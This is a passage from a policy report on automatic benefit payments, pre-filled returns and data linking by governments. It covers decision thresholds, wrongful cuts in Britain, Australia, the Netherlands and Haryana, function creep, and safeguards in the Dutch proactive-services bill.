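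The American simulation gives some idea of which items an agent should fill in. Among people who had an amount to report, the drafts got wages right for 90 percent and pensions for 81 percent, but capital gains for only 44 percent and a group of items that includes self-employment income and rent for 24 percent. Filling in wages looks sensible. An agent that filled in capital gains at that success rate would be wrong more often than right, and many people would leave its figure unchanged.

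The agent could ask people about many of the doubtful items, which would be much safer than guessing. Of the American returns with something wrong, 56 percent had only one problem, so a single well-chosen question might have been enough. Goodman and colleagues also estimated that about 8 million more returns would be correct if the IRS asked people about their marital status and dependents before drafting anything and got perfect answers.

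Sometimes the state suspects that a person has income or a deduction to report but doesn't know the amount. Finnish researchers combined registers of who owns flats with registers of who lives in them to identify owners who may be letting them out. In *Tax Compliance in the Rental Housing Market*, Eerola, Kosonen and colleagues (2023) report a randomised trial in which letters explaining that the tax office uses such information led more people to report rent and raised the amounts reported. An agent could similarly prompt people to supply the figure for a deduction they seem to be missing. The Finnish letters were about enforcement, though, and people may react differently to a message about money they could get.

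Benefit offices have the Finnish problem with missing deductions too. A mother who receives a child benefit claim that is already filled in may assume that it covers everything she can get, and miss other benefits she might have come across while looking for the form. She is probably still better off with the filled-in claim if she would otherwise have claimed nothing, whereas a taxpayer would have had to file anyway.

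The agent could list, next to the draft, the common benefits and deductions it didn't have the data to check. A tax office could test this cheaply by adding the list to a random half of its drafts and counting the extra claims. It would also need to count the incorrect claims, since the list may lead people to claim deductions they aren't entitled to.

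## What happens when the state acts on wrong data

A taxpayer can correct a wrong figure on a draft return before it takes effect. When an office pays someone, stops a payment or changes a register without asking, any mistake takes effect before the person can correct it, and they have to find it and get it undone. Whether an office should act without asking depends on how often it would be wrong and how much harm each mistake would do.

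### A rule for acting or asking

Software designers have faced the same choice. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a person's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to arrange a meeting. LookOut did nothing when the probability was low, asked the person when it was middling, and opened the calendar by itself only when it was high. Each threshold was the probability at which two of these options had equal expected value.

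A benefit office can use the same reasoning. Let *p* be the chance that a person is entitled to a benefit and wants it, *B* the good it does them if so, and *C* the harm of paying them if not, such as a later demand for the money. If doing nothing counts as zero, paying is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average. That beats doing nothing when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

The office could also make an offer. Suppose the offer costs almost nothing, a share *r* of the entitled people accept it, and nobody accepts by mistake. It is then worth *rpB*, and paying beats offering when

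(1 − *r*)*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

The left side is the good that the offer would fail to deliver, and the right side is the harm that it would prevent.

Suppose, for illustration, that paying an eligible family does 250 of good (*B*), paying an ineligible one does 1,000 of harm (*C*), and 40 percent of eligible families accept an offer (*r*). Paying automatically is then better than doing nothing once the office is 80 percent sure a family is eligible, but better than making an offer only above about 87 percent. If the office is 85 percent sure about each of 1,000 families, paying them all does 212,500 of good and 150,000 of harm, a net gain of 62,500, while offering gains 85,000. At 90 percent, paying gains 125,000 and offering gains 90,000.

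The more people accept an offer, the more certain the office has to be before it acts without asking. When Massachusetts stopped choosing health plans for people, about two-thirds of new members still enrolled, and with *r* at two-thirds the threshold rises to 92 percent. At 97 percent, the share of Estonian parents who used to apply for family benefits, the threshold is about 99 percent. Germany's plan to pay child benefit automatically only when there is no doubt therefore seems about right, though counting the time parents save would lower the threshold a little.

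This argument relies heavily on the assumption that nobody accepts a wrong offer. In the experiments with pre-filled tax returns, people often left wrong figures alone. If people who aren't entitled accept at the same rate *r* as people who are, an offer does *r* times the good and *r* times the harm of paying, and the office should pay whenever it is more than 80 percent sure. So the case for an offer depends on whether people can spot the mistake.

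The rule also has a moral weakness. It adds up gains and losses across families, so the gains of the 900 who are paid correctly can outweigh the losses of the 100 who end up in debt, although those 100 get nothing out of it and never agreed to take the risk. A state that acts on probabilities can answer this objection only by compensating the people harmed by its mistakes.

### When a third of the flags are wrong

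A false match is a linked record or flag that is wrong about the person. Offices that link records usually look for something rare, so even accurate matching is unreliable.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000,000 families receive child benefit and 2 percent of them have emigrated. The office compares its list with travel records and flags all 20,000 families that emigrated. It also wrongly flags 9,800 of the other 980,000 families, or 1 percent. About a third of the 29,800 flags are wrong, even though the matching was right about 99 percent of the families who stayed. If only half a percent had emigrated, about two-thirds of the flags would be wrong.

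In 2024 the British tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), ran a pilot in which the Home Office compared 200,000 randomly chosen child benefit claimants with airline data. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), 54 percent of the matches HMRC looked into were families no longer eligible. The other 46 percent were eligible or were dropped because payroll records showed a job in Britain. These figures imply that the matching wrongly flagged about 1 percent of the families still entitled, yet nearly half of the flags were wrong.

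### Britain stops child benefit on the strength of flight records

HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, and after a parent claims for a newborn it may have no further contact with them until the child is 16. Some families move abroad and don't report it.

HMRC knew that the airline data had flaws. Airlines send passengers' details before departure, so the data include people who cancelled their trip. HMRC used only flight data, so a family who flew out and came home by ferry appeared never to have returned. In the pilot, experienced staff therefore checked payroll records before contacting anyone, which removed 12 percent of the matches.

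Three things changed when HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025:

- It dropped the payroll check from the start of the process, because it was using temporary staff and thought the check too complicated for them.
- It sent people who had travelled to the European Economic Area a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, in place of a six-page one.
- The Home Office searched five years of travel instead of 12 months. Nobody had planned this, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun.

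By October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 families and asked them to prove that they lived in Britain. It asked for return tickets, a letter from the child's school, bank statements and a summary from the family doctor. Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, told parliament in September that about 14,400 of these families were eligible and about 9,300 were not.

The errors were much worse for people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came back through Dublin, because they returned over a land border where no airline recorded them. HMRC investigated 826 families in Northern Ireland, and 744 of them were eligible. An office that applies the rule with one average probability will miss a group like this, so it needs to estimate *p* separately wherever it has reason to expect a different error rate.

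Some of the 9,300 may have been eligible too, because HMRC ended the benefit of families who didn't answer. In January 2026, nobody had replied to letters or calls in about 5,600 cases that were still open, and HMRC presumed that these people had left the country, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. Most of them probably had, since families who move abroad don't get letters sent to their old address. But in the trials of letters and offers, many people who were owed money didn't reply either.

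HMRC gained little by suspending payments before it asked families about their eligibility. If it had written first and waited a month, it would have paid the 9,300 ineligible families for one more month. At £27.05 a week for a first child and £17.90 for each further one, this would have cost between £1 million and £2 million if they had one or two children each. HMRC put its total savings at about £60 million. It could have kept nearly all of that without cutting off 14,400 eligible families.

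Within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble, HMRC brought back a simpler payroll check and let people confirm by phone that they lived in Britain. By mid-November it had automatically restored 5,327 payments, and it backdated the money. It offered compensation to people who could show that they had lost money or suffered distress, and by April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people, an average of about £63.

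### True records, wrong conclusions

HMRC's trouble came mostly from incomplete records. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the records could be perfectly accurate and the result still wrong.

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government compared the income that welfare recipients had reported every fortnight with the yearly income that employers had reported to the tax office. Where the two disagreed, it spread the yearly figure evenly over the year. For example, if a student earned A$13,000 in six months of work and then spent six months unemployed and on benefits, averaging gave her an income of A$500 in each of the 26 fortnights. She then appeared to have hidden A$500 a fortnight while she was claiming, so the averaging created a false debt even though both records were correct.

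She had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years earlier. If she couldn't find them, the government used the average. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission later found that the social services department's lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme started, that the law didn't allow this use of averages. The government refunded the money and paid compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

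The Dutch childcare benefit scandal involved a benefit that parents had applied for, but it is relevant here because the tax authority paid it in advance, based on an estimate, and settled the account afterwards. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and the authority interpreted the law to mean that anyone who couldn't show they had paid their full share lost the whole year's benefit. A family that had received 12,000 euros and was 300 euros short on its own share could have to repay all 12,000. Officials also used a risk model that took nationality into account, and pursued some families as suspected fraudsters over small mistakes on a form, often without telling them what they had supposedly done wrong.

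Tens of thousands of parents fell into debt this way. The government resigned over it in January 2021 and promised affected parents at least 30,000 euros each. Appealing had done little for many of them, because the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019.

### Recorded as dead in Haryana

Haryana, a state in northern India, pays a monthly pension of 2,750 rupees, about $33, to people aged 60 and over whose income is low enough. In 2020 it began using a new database of families, the Parivar Pehchan Patra, to decide who qualifies. The database links several government databases, according to The Reporters' Collective, a group of investigative journalists.

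In September 2022, 103-year-old Dhuli Chand put on wedding clothes and rode a chariot, accompanied by a band, to convince officials in the city of Rohtak that he was alive. According to the Pulitzer Center, his pension had stopped six months earlier because government records showed him as dead. The burden of proving the mistake fell on him rather than on the state.

Nobody has a reliable count of such cases. In an answer to a legislator, the Haryana Assembly (2023) recorded 104,655 pensions stopped on the basis of the database between the start of 2022 and 18 February 2023. The state restored 67,614 of them, about 65 percent, after rechecking. Another official answer, in the Haryana Assembly's *Survey of Eligible Families* (2023), gives 21,034 pensions withheld since May 2022, so the two answers presumably count different things. The 104,655 include pensions stopped for reasons other than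 a recorded death, such as income, and some of those decisions were right.

For many people the correction was slow. The Tribune reported on 52 pensioners in three villages, including widows and disabled people, whom officials had marked as dead. They had gone a year without payment despite repeated visits to government offices. Rediff's *Haryana CM Saini Denies Opposition's Pension Cancellation Claims* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the chief minister called the opposition's claims about cancelled pensions baseless and said that more than two million elderly people now receive a pension.

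Between July 2022 and mid-March 2023, the state also used this database to find eligible people and approve 39,175 old-age pensions without waiting for applications (Haryana Assembly, 2023). It asked for each person's consent first, so people could turn down a pension offered in error, but nobody asked Chand before stopping his.

### Registered to vote by mistake

People usually notice and complain when an office wrongly takes something away from them. HMRC's phone lines, for example, filled up within weeks. Someone who is wrongly given something may not notice, or may have no reason to complain, so the mistake can last for years.

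Since 2016, Oregon has automatically registered people to vote when they deal with its motor vehicle agency, the DMV, and prove that they are citizens. Most of the faulty records arose because staff picked the wrong document from a drop-down menu, so someone who had shown a foreign passport, for example, could be recorded as a citizen. The DMV began looking for errors only after an outside body asked. It had found 1,259 faulty records by September 2024, according to its *After-Action Report Regarding Oregon Motor Voter Issues* (2024). The total has since reached 1,952, according to the Oregon Secretary of State's *DMV Automatic Voter Registration Error*.

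The error rate was low. After checking about 1.4 million records, reviewers had found 1,561 mistakes, or about one in 900 (Oregon Department of Transportation, *ODOT Motor Voter FAQs*). But each mistake could cause severe harm. Voting as a non-citizen is illegal in Oregon even if the state sent the ballot through no fault of the voter (OPB, 2025), and under US immigration law it can lead to deportation. In the terms of the rule, *C* is very large, so one mistake in 900 may still be too many.

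Only 44 of the 1,952 people voted, and many of them turned out to be citizens. The state has closed all 44 investigations, and the Secretary of State promised not to refer anyone for prosecution over the DMV's mistake, but that promise can't bind the federal government. The letter the office sent to everyone affected, in 14 languages, may be more useful because it says the DMV made the mistake, and an immigrant can show it to an immigration judge.

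The correction also caused errors. The state deactivated all of the faulty registrations at once, and many of the people affected have since confirmed that they are citizens. They had to contact their county office and show that they were eligible before they could get a ballot. An office should be as sure that it is right when it withdraws something it gave by mistake as when it takes away anything else.

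Because nobody complains about this kind of mistake, the office has to look for it. A DMV manager now checks every file at the end of the day before the data go out, and the Secretary of State's office compares a random sample with the DMV once a month, according to Newsday.

### How an unrequested payment becomes a debt

A payment that a family never asked for can turn into a debt if the office keeps paying after the facts have changed. The first payment for a newborn is easy to get right, but if the parents later separate or the family moves and the office doesn't hear about it, the debt can grow every month until somebody notices. BMAS's *Verordnung über den automatisierten Abruf von Daten der Träger der Leistungen* (2026), a draft regulation from Germany's labour ministry, acknowledges that the family benefits office regularly overpays child benefit for adult children because it learns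 the relevant facts late or incompletely, although other authorities often have them.

A parent who never filled in a form is also less likely to notice a mistake. On the German child benefit form, parents confirm that their details are correct and acknowledge that they have to report changes, according to the federal government's bill. Under the new law, these duties start when the notice arrives, and the family may know about them only if someone reads it. The Catholic charity Deutscher Caritasverband objected in its February 2026 *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung eines antragslosen Kindergeldes* that the procedure moves much of the responsibility for a correct decision onto families who had no part in making it.

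Caritas also describes, from its advice work, what happens when a family on basic income support has to repay child benefit. The job centre counts child benefit as income in the month it arrives and pays that much less in basic income support. If the family benefits office later takes the child benefit back, the job centre doesn't make up the difference. Suppose a family wrongly receives 259 euros a month for six months. Its basic income support falls by 1,554 euros, and it then has to repay 1,554 euros to the family benefits office, which leaves it 1,554 euros worse off than if it had never received the child benefit. In this case *C* is the full amount of the payment plus whatever the family has to borrow to repay it.

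### Remedies and where they run out

The simplest remedy for wrong payments is for the state not to reclaim money it paid by mistake. This protects the family and also lets the state pay more people directly instead of only offering them the money. In the invented example above, the harm of a wrong payment would fall from 1,000 to 250, the amount the state spent on the wrong person. Paying would then be better than offering once the payment was 63 percent likely to be correct, instead of 87 percent.

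The state needs to distinguish its own mistakes from the family's. Automatic payment makes this easier, because the family made no statement that could have been false. The state could bear the loss whenever a public body had the correct facts in its records, and recover money only if the family failed to report something it had clearly been told to report. South Korea plans to spare officials from having to recover overpayments when they apply on behalf of a household in crisis.

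Forgiving wrong payments costs money, though, and a finance ministry that can't recover them may respond by paying fewer people automatically. Germany limits its scheme partly because it doubts that it could recover wrong payments. Forgiveness also wouldn't have helped the immigrants registered to vote in Oregon, and it doesn't help someone whose pension has stopped.

For them the better protection is a check before any loss. When HMRC restarted its scheme in March 2026 it brought back the payroll check at the start, left out families in Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland, and gave people a month to reply before it suspended anything. Of about 650 cases closed by late July, almost half were ineligible. Roughly half of the letters therefore still went to families who were entitled, but those families kept their money while they answered. (In the first rollout the ineligible cases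 took longer to close, so the final share may be higher.)

A check is only as accurate as the records it uses. Payroll data don't cover the self-employed, so a childminder who works for herself is more likely than a nurse to get a letter. A month's notice doesn't help someone who never opens the letter, so before an office stops a person's payment because they haven't replied, it should try to reach them another way, as it would if it were offering them money.

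Having a human make the final decision, as people often suggest, helps only if that person has information the system lacks and the authority to overrule it. HMRC told the auditors that its staff, not software, took every decision to suspend a payment, but this didn't prevent the errors. With the payroll check gone, the person approving a suspension presumably had little information beyond the flag itself. The pensioners in the Haryana villages met many officials in a year of visits, and evidently none of the officials could or would change the entry.

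The phone line that HMRC opened in the autumn of 2025 is a better model, because the person who answered could restore the payment. By mid-November HMRC had settled 76 percent of the cases that ended in the family's favour. But the National Audit Office thinks the check probably became easier to pass, which may partly explain why HMRC found only 38 percent of the matches ineligible, compared with 54 percent in the pilot. Some families who had emigrated probably kept their benefit. That seems acceptable given how the harms compare, at least for a benefit of about £117 a month.

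The notice should state which data the office used. If a letter gives the date of a flight and says the office has no record of a return, a mother in Belfast can reply in one sentence that she came home through Dublin. If she gets a form with 70 standard questions instead, she has to document her whole life in the UK because she doesn't know which fact is in doubt.

The notice has to explain the inference as well as the data. A Robodebt letter could have quoted the student's yearly income correctly, and she would have seen no error unless the letter also told her that the government had divided that income by 26. Caritas reports that people often overlook information that appears only in the section on legal remedies, so it wants the notice to show prominently which parent the office chose to pay and how to change that.

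## Does data linked to help people end up being used to police them?

In the cases so far, most of the harm came from records that were wrong or that officials misread. Accurate records raise a different worry, because an office can use them to find people who get too much as well as people who get too little.

Suppose an office compares household earnings with benefit payments. A cashier whose hours fell by half in March is entitled to 300 euros a month but gets nothing. Her neighbour still gets 300 euros a month, although his partner found a full-time job in March and they no longer qualify. The office checks both households against the same registers, and a single query for payments that differ from what the records show a household is entitled to finds both. If the office only wants to help, it has to discard the neighbour's result or limit the query to underpaid households.

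The office also has a financial reason to keep the result. Finding the cashier costs the state 3,600 euros a year, and stopping the neighbour's payments saves the same amount. A government short of money will therefore be tempted to use the link to cut spending, just as the Dutch government planned in spring 2026 to drop part of its outreach.

### How a purpose drifts

Purpose limitation is the legal rule that data collected for one purpose may not be freely used for another. It is meant to prevent function creep, in which data or systems gradually come to be used for other purposes.

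In 2020 Singapore's government told people that it would use data from its contact-tracing programme only to trace coronavirus infections. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could also get the data for criminal investigations. The government then passed a law limiting police access to investigations of serious crimes such as murder and terrorism.

The Danish municipality of Gladsaxe wanted to use linked data to find children who needed help early. According to the research group AlgorithmWatch, the plan gave families points for warning signs: 3,000 for a parent's mental illness, 1,000 for a missed doctor's appointment, 500 for unemployment and 300 for a missed dentist's appointment. A high score would have alerted social workers, who can offer support but can also start the process of removing a child from the family. The score would also have given a depressed parent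 a reason to avoid a diagnosis.

The national government wanted to let other municipalities do the same. It shelved the idea at the end of 2018 after heavy criticism, around the time a thief stole a computer holding data on about 20,000 Gladsaxe residents.

Denmark's benefit agency, Udbetaling Danmark, pays child benefit automatically to most parents and also searches linked records for fraud. In *Coded Injustice* (2024), Amnesty International criticised the agency for using up to 60 algorithmic models to flag people for investigation. One model is used to identify people who claim benefits as single but may not live alone, partly from living arrangements that seem unusual. Another checks for ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. Amnesty called this mass surveillance and argued that it probably counts as social scoring, which EU law bans.

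The agency replied that its data collection has a legal basis and rejected the comparison with social scoring. The legal claim is probably right, since parliament gave the agency these powers, but it doesn't address the complaint. A parent can't easily accept automatic child benefit and stay out of the fraud checks, because the same agency runs both.

### South Korea's search for households in crisis

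South Korea has searched its records for households in crisis since the end of 2015. The system uses more than 40 kinds of record, including electricity and water cut-offs and unpaid health insurance premiums, and sends local welfare offices the names of people who seem to be in trouble. In 2021 it flagged about 1.3 million people.

Until now, the system has treated utility bills as a sign of crisis only when a household has been behind for three months in a row. Under the May 2026 package, Asia Business Daily reports, it will also detect sudden changes in utility use before any bill is overdue. This could identify people the three-month rule misses, such as a pensioner who pays every bill on time by leaving the heating off.

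It also requires data on many more people. A list of unpaid bills covers only people who haven't paid, but spotting a sudden change requires a record of normal use for every household the system covers, and South Korea has more than 20 million households.

A drop in use may mean that someone can't afford heating or that a daughter has left for university, but a suspicious official might conclude that nobody lives there. Dutch courts accept extremely low water use as evidence that a benefit claimant doesn't live at the address they gave, and the claimant can lose the benefit as a result. A Korean office could use the meter data it already has in the same way.

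If the 4.3 percent approval rate for 2016 to 2021 applied to the 1.3 million people flagged in 2021, only about 56,000 of them would have received basic living support. Many of the others received lesser help, such as a referral to a charity.

A low approval rate can mean that the search flags people who aren't poor, or that it flags poor people whom the rules exclude. More data would help only with the first problem. The package also addresses the second by broadening the official definition of a crisis, reviewing the asset limits and letting local committees approve households that narrowly miss the criteria. These changes would help more people without monitoring any more people.

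Staffing also limits the yield. South Korea has about 24,000 welfare officials in its town and township offices, so 1.3 million flags a year is roughly one a week for each of them, on top of their other work. A system that flags people earlier will give officials more names, but the government plans to hire staff only gradually.

### Weighing the people watched against the people helped

A Dutch pilot for a top-up for poor pensioners had a similar result. The SVB, which pays state pensions as well as child benefit, compared its files with the income records of the UWV, the employee insurance agency, and wrote to 995 people who seemed entitled. According to Tweede Kamer's *Advies Afdeling advisering Raad van State en nader rapport* (2025), 75 percent of them did not qualify, often because the income records left out their business profits or foreign pensions. Another 20 percent never replied.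 Only 28 households got the money, about one for every 36 letters.

Whether that ratio is acceptable depends on what happens to the data about everyone else. Let *W* be the number of people whose records the office searches, *H* the number it helps and *b* the value of the help to each of them. Let *q* be the chance that the data about a person later leak or that someone uses them against that person, and *c* the harm if so. Ignoring the cost of running the search, it does more good than harm when

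*Hb* > *Wqc*

If the top-up is worth 3,000 euros to each household, then with 28 awards from 995 people, the expected harm per person, *qc*, has to stay below about 84 euros. A one percent chance of losing 8,400 euros would reach that limit. The real limit is lower, because the SVB also searched the records of pensioners it didn't write to. But an office can greatly reduce *q* by hiding the data from its staff and deleting them quickly, so a low yield is much more worrying when the data are kept.

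The Dutch government accepts part of this reasoning. In its answer to the Council of State, which advises on bills, it wrote that the less an outreach scheme achieves, the sooner the scheme should stop processing the health data of a whole group. It didn't say how little would be too little.

The Dutch government's estimate of the benefits is less convincing. *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (Tweede Kamer, 2026), its written answers to members of parliament, cites research that puts the social benefits of proactive outreach at more than 2.2 billion euros a year, including 1.93 billion from better health. Yet the government expects to spend only about 48 million euros more a year on benefit payments. Each extra euro would have to produce more than 40 euros of social benefit, so the research presumably assumed that far more people would claim.

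### Tax and health records in the United States

The United States shows how quickly a government can turn records against the people in them. Immigrants without legal status can file tax returns with a special taxpayer number, and many did so because a 1970s law makes returns confidential.

In April 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to give address data to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), relying on an exception for criminal investigations. ICE requested data on 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS handed over data on about 47,000. A federal judge halted the sharing in November. In February 2026 she found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,700 times, because ICE's requests lacked information the law requires. That month, an appeals court in a separate case declined to block the arrangement.

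Data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, had weaker protection. In a 2013 memo, ICE promised not to use information from applications for health coverage to enforce immigration law. In June 2025 the federal government gave the Department of Homeland Security data on Medicaid members in several states, and in July it agreed to let ICE search the records of all 79 million members.

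A group of states sued. In August a federal judge temporarily blocked the use of their data for immigration enforcement, because the government hadn't properly explained its change of policy. The government then wrote an explanation, and in late December the judge allowed it to start sharing basic details, such as addresses and immigration status, in January 2026, but not medical records.

Citizens and legal residents also have reason to worry. A child who is a citizen can have Medicaid while living with a parent without legal status, and the address on the child's record is also the parent's.

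### Whether people stay away

There is good evidence that people avoid an office when they expect it to use their data against them. Marcella Alsan and Crystal Yang studied Secure Communities, a programme that let ICE check the fingerprints of anyone the local police arrested. The government introduced it in different counties at different times between 2008 and 2013, which let them compare places before and after it arrived. Enrolment in food assistance and subsidised health insurance fell among Hispanic citizens, even though ICE couldn't deport them. The fall was larger where fear of deportation was greatest, and smaller in cities that refused to cooperate with ICE.

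Sarah Brayne's *Surveillance and System Avoidance* (2014) found that Americans who had been in contact with the police or the courts were less likely than similar people without such contact to deal with hospitals, banks, formal employers and schools, all of which keep records. They were no less likely to volunteer or take part in religious groups, which mostly don't keep records, so it is less plausible that they were simply withdrawing from public life.

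Both studies concern people who risked deportation, arrest or losing a relative. A pensioner overpaid 40 euros a month has much less to fear, and most people probably wouldn't give up help over that. The Dutch government cites a 2023 survey in which most people valued receiving information about social security. But outreach is meant for the minority who don't claim, and the Council of State lists fear of having to repay money among their reasons. A letter that begins by showing how much the benefit office knows about them could confirm that fear.

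### The Dutch bill on proactive services

The Netherlands is trying to write this separation into law. Bill 36 799, which would let offices share data to reach people who don't claim benefits, applies to the UWV, the SVB and municipalities. It doesn't add automatic payments, so in this report's terms it covers notices and offers.

Each body may search its own files for this purpose. It may get data from the others, or from outsiders, only if a government decree lists them. The version that the ministry published for consultation, Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid's *Besluit proactieve dienstverlening SZW*, includes these exchanges:

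- The SVB may use the UWV's income records to find pensioners who seem entitled to the top-up.
- Municipalities may get from the UWV the names of people who have had a claim refused, or whose benefit ends within three months, if their household income suggests that they qualify for social assistance.
- Municipalities may also learn from the UWV or the SVB about debts, seizures of part of someone's benefit and missed payments, so that they can offer help with debt.

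Sensitive data such as ethnicity are off limits, but health data are not. Receiving a disability benefit, for instance, counts as health data and is a good clue that someone qualifies for a top-up.

EU data protection law already lets people object to the use of their data, but an office can weigh the objection against its own reasons and refuse. The bill adds an opt-out that the office can't refuse and must mention by first contact. People can opt out of one benefit or all the benefits a body provides. Each body deletes its list of objectors after at most five years and then asks again.

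A resident who wants all three bodies to stop has to tell each of them. MPs asked for a single register, but the government replied that this would require the bodies to share data about people who had objected to such sharing. That is a fair point, but people who want to be left alone will find it tiresome to object three times.

As with Estonia's offers, people can refuse only after the search, and those it rejects get no letter. After people opt out, the bodies may still use their data for statistics on non-take-up.

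The most important safeguard is a ban on using the data for enforcement. Under the government's draft, the UWV, the SVB and municipalities may not suspend, withdraw or reclaim a benefit using data they receive for proactive services. The Council of State thought the wording covered only data from other organisations, and the government clarified that it also covers data the three bodies supply to each other.

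The ban still leaves two large gaps. It covers only data that another body has supplied, not what an office finds by searching its own files. It also applies to the copy of a record, not the facts in it. Dutch municipalities already receive signals, under separate powers, when someone on social assistance seems to have other income. An official who may not use the copy supplied for helping people can therefore often get the same figure from the copy supplied for enforcement.

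Edgar Mulder of the far-right PVV proposed replacing the ban with permission to use the data for enforcement within existing law. The minister advised the house to vote against the amendment because helping and enforcing are different purposes, according to a copy of the minister's letter on 1848.nl, *Appreciatie amendement van het lid Edgar Mulder ter vervanging van nr. 37* (2026).

Mulder could reasonably have argued that taxpayers may wonder why an official who comes across fraud should ignore it. The best answer is that the state has other ways to look for overpayments but few ways to reach people who distrust it, and it would lose those people if its offers of help doubled as inspections. The office can also use some of what it learns without punishing anyone. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that officials who notice a relevant change in someone's records can point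 it out before a debt builds up.

The data protection authority objected that the legal basis was too vague and said parliament should specify in the act which data the bodies may exchange. The government left the details to the decree because it can amend a decree faster when needs change. A later government could widen the exchanges just as quickly, without passing a new act.

The range of data had already widened before the law took effect. In January 2026 the bill didn't let municipalities receive data from the tax authority, and the government left any extension to the next cabinet. But the Council of State had doubted that, without such data, the bill would do better than the pilot. The lower house passed the bill on 29 September 2026, and Enneking (2026) reports in *Kamer stemt in met Wet proactieve dienstverlening* that municipalities may now exchange information with the tax authority.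 Each step was sensible, since better data mean fewer useless letters, but by the same reasoning a low yield will always look like a reason to link more records.

The government expects modest results. It forecasts, based on the SVB's pilot, that 2.5 percent of non-claimants would take up social assistance, and it uses the same figure for the pensioners' top-up. For another top-up, which it can offer people while they apply for unemployment benefit, it assumes about 20 percent, because an experiment raised the number of these top-ups by that much. People already dealing with the office respond far better, and helping them takes much less searching.

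The bill still needs the Senate's approval. The cabinet hadn't yet discussed the decree when the minister sent parliament a draft at the end of August, and the funding for social assistance outreach is a one-off sum for 2027, according to 1848.nl's *Dekking proactieve dienstverlening (algemene bijstand)* (2026).

### In the place of SyRI

The draft decree also removes the remaining rules for SyRI, a Dutch system that combined records on benefits, taxes, housing and much else to score people's risk of fraud. The authorities used it in poor neighbourhoods and didn't tell residents how it scored them. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped it, ruling that the law behind it violated the right to private life because nobody outside could check how the system worked.

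SyRI's rules were in chapter 5a of the decree that implements the Dutch law on the organisation of work and income. The draft replaces them in that chapter with the rules for proactive services. Many of the same bodies are involved, including the UWV, the SVB, municipalities and, since September, the tax authority.

The new scheme differs from SyRI because it doesn't score anyone for fraud, it lists the data that each body may see, and it notifies people about the search if it finds them. But the same connections between registers would work for helping people or for policing them, so the difference between the two schemes depends on the safeguards.

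### Which safeguards outlast a government

The main safeguards prevent different things, and a government that wanted to use the data for enforcement could undo some of them much more easily than others.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it doesn't prevent | After a change of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ban on enforcement use | Officials openly basing a penalty on the data | Officials getting the same facts under another power | A new majority can repeal it, but only in public |
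| Yes-or-no query | A second store of incomes that staff can browse or thieves can steal | Someone changing the question | The connection remains, with a different question |
| Log that citizens can read | Secret use | Open use that the law allows | Depends on the new government keeping it running |
| Deletion | Later use of old data | A new search of the original registers | Protects whatever is already gone |

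The strength of a legal ban depends on whether it rests on a memo, a statute or a treaty. The American memo on health data failed as soon as a new administration reversed the policy. The tax law held up better because a judge could enforce it, but she ruled three months after the IRS had handed over the addresses. A court can order an agency to stop using data, but officials will still know the addresses they have already visited. A ruling based on a human rights treaty, like the one against SyRI, probably lasts longest, because a new majority in parliament can't overturn it with a simple vote.

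A yes-or-no query avoids this problem by never moving the data. The draft decree requires encryption that prevents the SVB from seeing pensioners' incomes and the UWV from learning anything about a person except their citizen number and whether they have reached pension age. An algorithm estimates the person's net income, and presumably the SVB learns only whether they might qualify.

In a 2026 committee debate (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een wetgevingsoverleg*), one MP worried that municipalities would learn about old people's savings and that hackers could steal the information, as they had recently stolen 500,000 documents from the town of Epe. Another MP, Don Ceder, suggested that the tax authority send only a tick for each person who meets the criteria.

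A tick showing that someone seems to qualify for help is safer to share than a tax return, but an office can still use it to police people. If a municipality asks about everyone who already receives social assistance, the missing ticks show whom it may be overpaying. The system therefore has to refuse questions about current recipients, and engineers should build that refusal into the software of the body that answers, so that the municipality can't switch it off by itself.

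Logs let people discover misuse but don't stop it. Estonia's data tracker is one such log, though it still covers only a small share of state databases. Even a complete log would have done little for the Medicaid members beyond letting them learn of the transfer sooner, because the transfer was official policy.

Deletion is the only one of the four that a later government can't reverse. Under the draft Dutch decree, each body must destroy the data once it has informed the person or helped them apply, and after twelve months at the latest. The original registers remain, so a new government could run the search again, but it wouldn't inherit years of lists of people who seemed poor or in debt. Short deadlines matter most for data that exist only because of the outreach, such as South Korea's records of changes in each household's electricity use.

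AI agents would create more data of this kind. An agent that reads a maternity ward's note and concludes that a mother is probably raising her child alone has produced information that no register held. The Dutch ban on using data for enforcement covers data that one body supplies to another, so it doesn't seem to cover what an agent infers from an office's own files. An investigator could ask for the agent's notes, drafts and conversation with the mother.

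An office that uses such an agent should protect the agent's conclusions as strictly as the records they are based on. It should delete the working notes when the mother accepts or declines the offer, and keep only the claim she approved. It should also give the agent no tool for reporting people to investigators. Without these safeguards, the mother would be wise not to answer the agent's questions.

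## What counts as consent, and what the law requires

If the mother answers the agent's questions, she has agreed that the office may use her answers, but she hasn't agreed to receive the sole carer's benefit or to let the agent file the claim in her name. People call all three consent, and she can give any one without the others.

She might let the office read the maternity ward's note to check whether she qualifies, then turn the benefit down because she expects the father to move back in. She might want the money but object to anyone reading the note, and offer her lease as proof instead. Or she might agree to both but want to write the statement about her household herself, since she may be held responsible for it.

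Data protection law governs whether the office may use the note. Benefit law governs whether she can refuse the money and whether she has to apply for it. The law on representation, including powers of attorney, governs whether anyone else can sign for her. If she consents to one of these things, that probably doesn't settle the others.

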